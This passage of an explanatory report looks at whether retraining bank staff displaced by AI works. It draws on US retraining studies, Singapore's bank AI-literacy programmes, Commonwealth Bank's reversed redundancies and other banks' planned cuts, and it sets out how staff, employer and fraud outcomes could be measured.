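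Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 1.9 million periods of training, up to 2024. They now emphasise a steep rise, from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024, rather than one average for workers from AI-exposed jobs. They had earlier linked the strong recent results to a shortage of workers that made employers more willing to hire people with a new qualification. They now attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. The new abstract leaves out the 29% figure. Both versions suggest that moving away from exposed work pays better, but the revised version is more favourable to training in AI skills.

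A second study of the same programme, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), found less encouraging results. It covered about 23 million periods of participation, only about 5% of which included formal training. Among participants with complete enough records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. More than three-quarters of those who received training earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29% to work with fewer routine manual tasks.

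The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jacobs and Canedy mostly looked at people who got advice and job matching, and they measured how routine a job was, not whether AI could do it. They also think much of the rise in pay was recovery from a temporary setback, a problem Hyman and colleagues tried to remove by comparing matched workers. Their figures probably overstate the programme's benefits, because they exclude people who never found work. Jacobs and Canedy point out that older randomised trials of American training schemes found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. Returns of $2,900 a quarter came in years when employers were short of staff, so it would be unwise to count on them in a weak job market.

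### Why an employer's own staff may do better or worse

A fraud reviewer who moves to another team is in a very different position from an unemployed cashier. Karen Ni, who co-wrote the matched study, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job* (2025) that most people in the study had lower incomes and had lost their jobs for all kinds of reasons, such as an office closing. She did not think the results justified telling everyone to take a training course.

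The biggest difference is what would have happened without the training. The matched study compares trainees with other people looking for work. A bank employee might otherwise have kept the old job, moved to another team without a course, or been made redundant. If the employee moves to a new role on the same salary, the return is zero compared with keeping the old job, but could be a year's pay compared with redundancy. An employer therefore can't say how much its programme helped staff without saying which of these would otherwise have happened.

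An employer also has fewer kinds of jobs to offer. The American trainees could become nurses or lorry drivers, and the revised study found that most of the recent gains came from leaving exposed occupations. A bank can move people only into the work it has, much of which is reading, writing and checking records. A certificate is also less useful to a manager who has known the employee for years than to an employer who doesn't know them.

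An employer, however, knows which job it is training someone for. Jacobs and Canedy found that employer-led schemes, especially apprenticeships, had the highest success rate. But apprenticeships made up only about 2% of the programme's training in 2023–24, and the people who got them may have been stronger candidates, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Hyman and colleagues left on-the-job training to future research.

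Many employers say they prefer to retrain people. Fortune (2025) reported that in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, 47% of the region's manufacturers that used AI planned to retrain workers within six months, but only 14% had done so that year. Among service companies, 13% planned layoffs, up from 1%. The survey did not measure whether the retraining worked.

### Singapore's 35,000 bank employees

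Singapore has perhaps the most ambitious training programme for bank staff. In October 2025 Chee Hong Tat, the deputy chairman of its central bank, said that the three local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, would train all 35,000 of their employees in the country within one to two years. The commitment in Chee (2025), *Speech*, is to "AI literacy", which covers subjects such as writing prompts, the principles of AI, governance and ethics. An employee can complete this training and stay in the same job. More than half of the staff had already had it when Chee spoke. The Straits Times' *Inside Singapore's AI bootcamp to retrain 35,000 bankers* describes the programme as retraining, which suggests that all of them are preparing for new work.

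The programme has grown since then. Twenty-three banks, insurers and other firms now plan to train their whole Singapore workforce by 2028 (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *23 financial institutions commit to train 80,000 Singapore staff in AI skills*). They will also redesign some jobs in operations, the department that processes transactions and paperwork. Operations staff will learn skills including handling exceptions, overseeing risk and validating AI output, according to The Straits Times' *80,000 to get critical AI skills training*. Much of this is review work, as in the simulated redesign of Civil Service jobs.

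Only some of the staff change jobs, and the published figures mostly count training instead. DBS, the largest of the three banks, said in February 2025 that it had identified about 13,000 employees for new training and that more than 10,000 had started, according to Chiang's *13,000 DBS employees to learn AI, data skills*. finews.asia's *DBS Reskills 11,000 Staff as AI Reshapes Banking Jobs* later reported that over 11,000 people in roles that AI is significantly changing had completed some training. Neither figure shows how many people moved to a different job, whether their pay rose, or whether they were still there a year later.

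Some staff have moved into new roles. Tan See Leng (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Trade and Industry*, said that DBS had reorganised 12 areas of work. Assistants to its private bankers, for instance, became "client enablement partners", who leave routine tasks to AI and spend more time with clients. Indiplomacy's *Deputy PM urges financial firms to upskill, not just slash headcount* (2026) reports that DBS customer service officers moved into jobs such as "AI Agent Monitoring Manager" and "Gen AI Evaluator". The example closest to fraud review is at the insurer Prudential, which, according to Chee, was training 11 compliance and technology security staff for wider roles that include governing AI. Eleven is a realistic number for such specialist jobs, but that many jobs wouldn't absorb a large alert-review team.

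DBS also expected to cut jobs. In February 2025 its chief executive, Piyush Gupta, said about 4,000 of the bank's 8,000 to 9,000 temporary and contract staff would go over three years as AI took over more of their work. Bloomberg Law's *DBS Sees Job Cuts of 4,000 Temp Staff as AI Replaces Roles* (2025) reports that permanent staff would not be affected. DBS told Marketing-Interactive that it would make the cuts by not renewing contracts when they ended (*DBS to cut 4,000 contract and temp jobs as AI replaces roles*).

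The head of human resources at DBS described its approach as "save people, not jobs". The bank may well be keeping that promise to its permanent employees, but not to the roughly half of its temporary workers who are due to leave. The Business Times' *DBS, OCBC, UOB shed nearly 3,000 jobs in 2025* reports that the three banks' combined worldwide staff fell by 2,806, or 2.6%, with DBS accounting for 1,624. The banks have not said how many of the lost jobs were temporary. OCBC and UOB say they are not cutting jobs because of AI. That can be true even as their workforces shrink, if they don't replace people who leave.

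### Cuts at other banks, and one reversal

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would make 45 customer service employees redundant because a voice bot would answer calls. It reversed the decision in August and told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it had been wrong to conclude it no longer needed the roles. According to the Cootamundra Herald, the bank apologised and let the employees choose whether to stay, move to another job at the bank or leave. The 45 jobs were half of the 90 it had cut.

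The bank admitted only that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations", and did not say that the bot had failed. The Finance Sector Union had taken it to Australia's workplace tribunal and was collecting members' accounts of rising workloads, so pressure from staff probably also mattered. The case provides little evidence about retraining, but it shows how hard it can be to predict which jobs a new system will make unnecessary. The bank discovered its mistake within weeks, while the experienced staff were still available.

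Other banks plan much larger reductions. The Business Times reported in May 2026 that HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices, where staff typically check transactions and handle compliance. Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. Nordea planned to cut up to 1,500 jobs, and a Danish union leader said she saw no connection between that number and what AI can do.

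HSBC was only considering its job cuts, while Standard Chartered had announced a plan. Neither bank's figure is a count of people AI has replaced. The European Banking Federation, which represents banks, thinks labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions may push European banks towards retraining. Banks can also retrain staff and cut jobs. In October 2025, HSBC was among the firms that received an award in Singapore for retraining staff as they adopted AI, about seven months before the reports that it might cut 20,000 jobs.

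JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in early 2026 that AI had displaced people at the bank and "we offered them other jobs". Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), who run a company that tracks how banks use AI, quote him in a newsletter arguing that deep cuts are premature. They add that eight of the top ten banks in their AI index kept or increased their headcount in 2025. That may be because successful banks can afford both more AI and more people. Offering someone another job is a good outcome only if the job is suitable and the person takes it.

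### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Retraining works" can mean that staff keep their jobs and pay, that the employer benefits, or that fewer innocent people are flagged and less fraud gets through. A programme can achieve any one of these without the others. If a bank moves its best fraud reviewers into sales, they may earn more and bring in new business while the bank misses more fraud. Dismissing reviewers who approved every automated decision without reading it harms the staff and saves the bank money, but doesn't change its fraud decisions.

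| | Staff's jobs and pay | Employer's gain | Wrong flags and missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman and colleagues | Earnings, compared with similar people | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jacobs and Canedy | Earnings and type of work, before and after | Not measured | Not measured |
| Singapore's banks | People trained, and total headcount | Time saved on particular tasks | Not measured |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 people offered their jobs back | Bank found it still needed the roles | Not measured |
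| HSBC and Standard Chartered | Possible or planned cuts | Savings expected, not yet measured | Not measured |
| JPMorgan | Other jobs offered, but not how many people accepted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Deutsche Bank's surveillance tool | Not measured | Less manual work, but no amount given | 25% fewer false positives |

The only figure in the last column comes from new software. Deutsche Bank uses AI agents to gather evidence on alerts about possible misconduct by traders, and an analyst still decides whether to close or escalate each one. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that the system helped the bank cut false positives by 25%. The bank did not retrain the analysts for different work to achieve this. The figure doesn't count missed misconduct, and a system can reduce false positives just by raising fewer alerts.

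The employer's gains have a similar problem, because most of them come from AI tools and would exist without any retraining. Indiplomacy mentions S$1 billion in economic value at DBS, but this is the bank's estimate for all its AI and data analytics. Chee said that an AI tool at Bank of Singapore, which belongs to OCBC, had cut the time needed to draft a report on the source of a client's wealth from ten days to one hour. Banks write these reports partly to avoid handling criminal money. The time saved is a real benefit, but to know whether the reports are as good as before, the bank would have to compare how often the old and new ones miss a suspicious source of wealth.

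Public subsidies also make the benefit to employers harder to judge. The Institute of Banking and Finance, which runs Singapore's programme with the banks, can cover up to 90% of an employee's salary during some retraining. If someone earns S$5,000 a month and retrains for three months, their salary costs S$15,000, of which the bank might pay only S$1,500. The bank could then profit from the move even if it is worth much less than the full cost of the training. The subsidy may be reasonable if it keeps people off unemployment benefits, but a fair account of the programme has to include the public money.

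A bank could measure the effects of retraining on staff, on itself and on fraud decisions fairly cheaply, because large programmes can't train everyone at once. It could randomly choose which eligible reviewers start first and compare them with those still waiting. Their pay and whether they stay would show the effect on staff, and their output and the cost of the course would show the effect on the bank. To measure the effect on fraud decisions, the bank would also have to track the alerts, because reviewers who leave the queue stop making those decisions. The randomised comparison of alert teams described earlier would do this.

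### Who is left out

An employer's success rate for retraining depends heavily on whom it counts. Suppose a bank has 100 alert reviewers, 60 permanent and 40 on temporary contracts. It retrains the 60, all of whom stay, and lets the 40 contracts run out. The bank can truthfully report that it made nobody redundant and kept every employee it retrained, although 40% of the people who did the work have gone. Following all 100 for a year would give a much better idea of what happened to them.

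Employers can easily leave temporary staff out of retraining because their contracts end without anyone having to decide about each person. Employers also have less reason to train someone who is about to leave. Yet organisations often use temporary workers for the kind of routine checking that software is taking over, as HMRC did in the Child Benefit exercise. Those who lose their jobs may end up in the public programmes that Hyman and colleagues studied, without the help from an employer that seems to improve the chances of success.

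Clerical workers are also at a disadvantage. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million American workers, or 4.2% of those studied, are in occupations that are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Most of these occupations are clerical or administrative. Workers in exposed occupations won't necessarily lose their jobs, but a failed retraining programme would harm this group most.

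Older employees may find retraining harder too. Jacobs and Canedy found that success declined with age, and their figures may understate the problem because they leave out people who never found work. The Straits Times interviewed a branch manager in her 60s who had worked at a Singapore bank for more than 40 years. Her colleagues take their online AI courses after work because the branch is too busy during the day. A bank might record this as training provided, even though staff use some of their evenings for it.

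People the bank never hires, such as an applicant who would have started as a junior alert reviewer, are the hardest to count because they don't appear in any figure on redundancies or retraining. Walter Theseira, an economist in Singapore, told the newspaper that firms can shrink without layoffs by leaving jobs empty when people go. In the New York survey, 23% of service companies expected AI to make them hire fewer people, while 12% expected to hire more. The reduction in hiring so far was concentrated in jobs that require a degree.

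Without those junior jobs, fewer people will learn the work before they have to oversee it, as Bainbridge warned. Singapore's Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that young people must get the chance to "build strong foundations" as AI takes on routine work.

In Singapore, DBS expected to take on more than 500 young people in 2026, including interns, and UOB aims to hire 100 graduates over three years for a programme with specialised training and mentoring by experienced data staff. These schemes teach people to work with data and AI, but a future fraud investigator also needs to decide real cases and find out which of those decisions were wrong.
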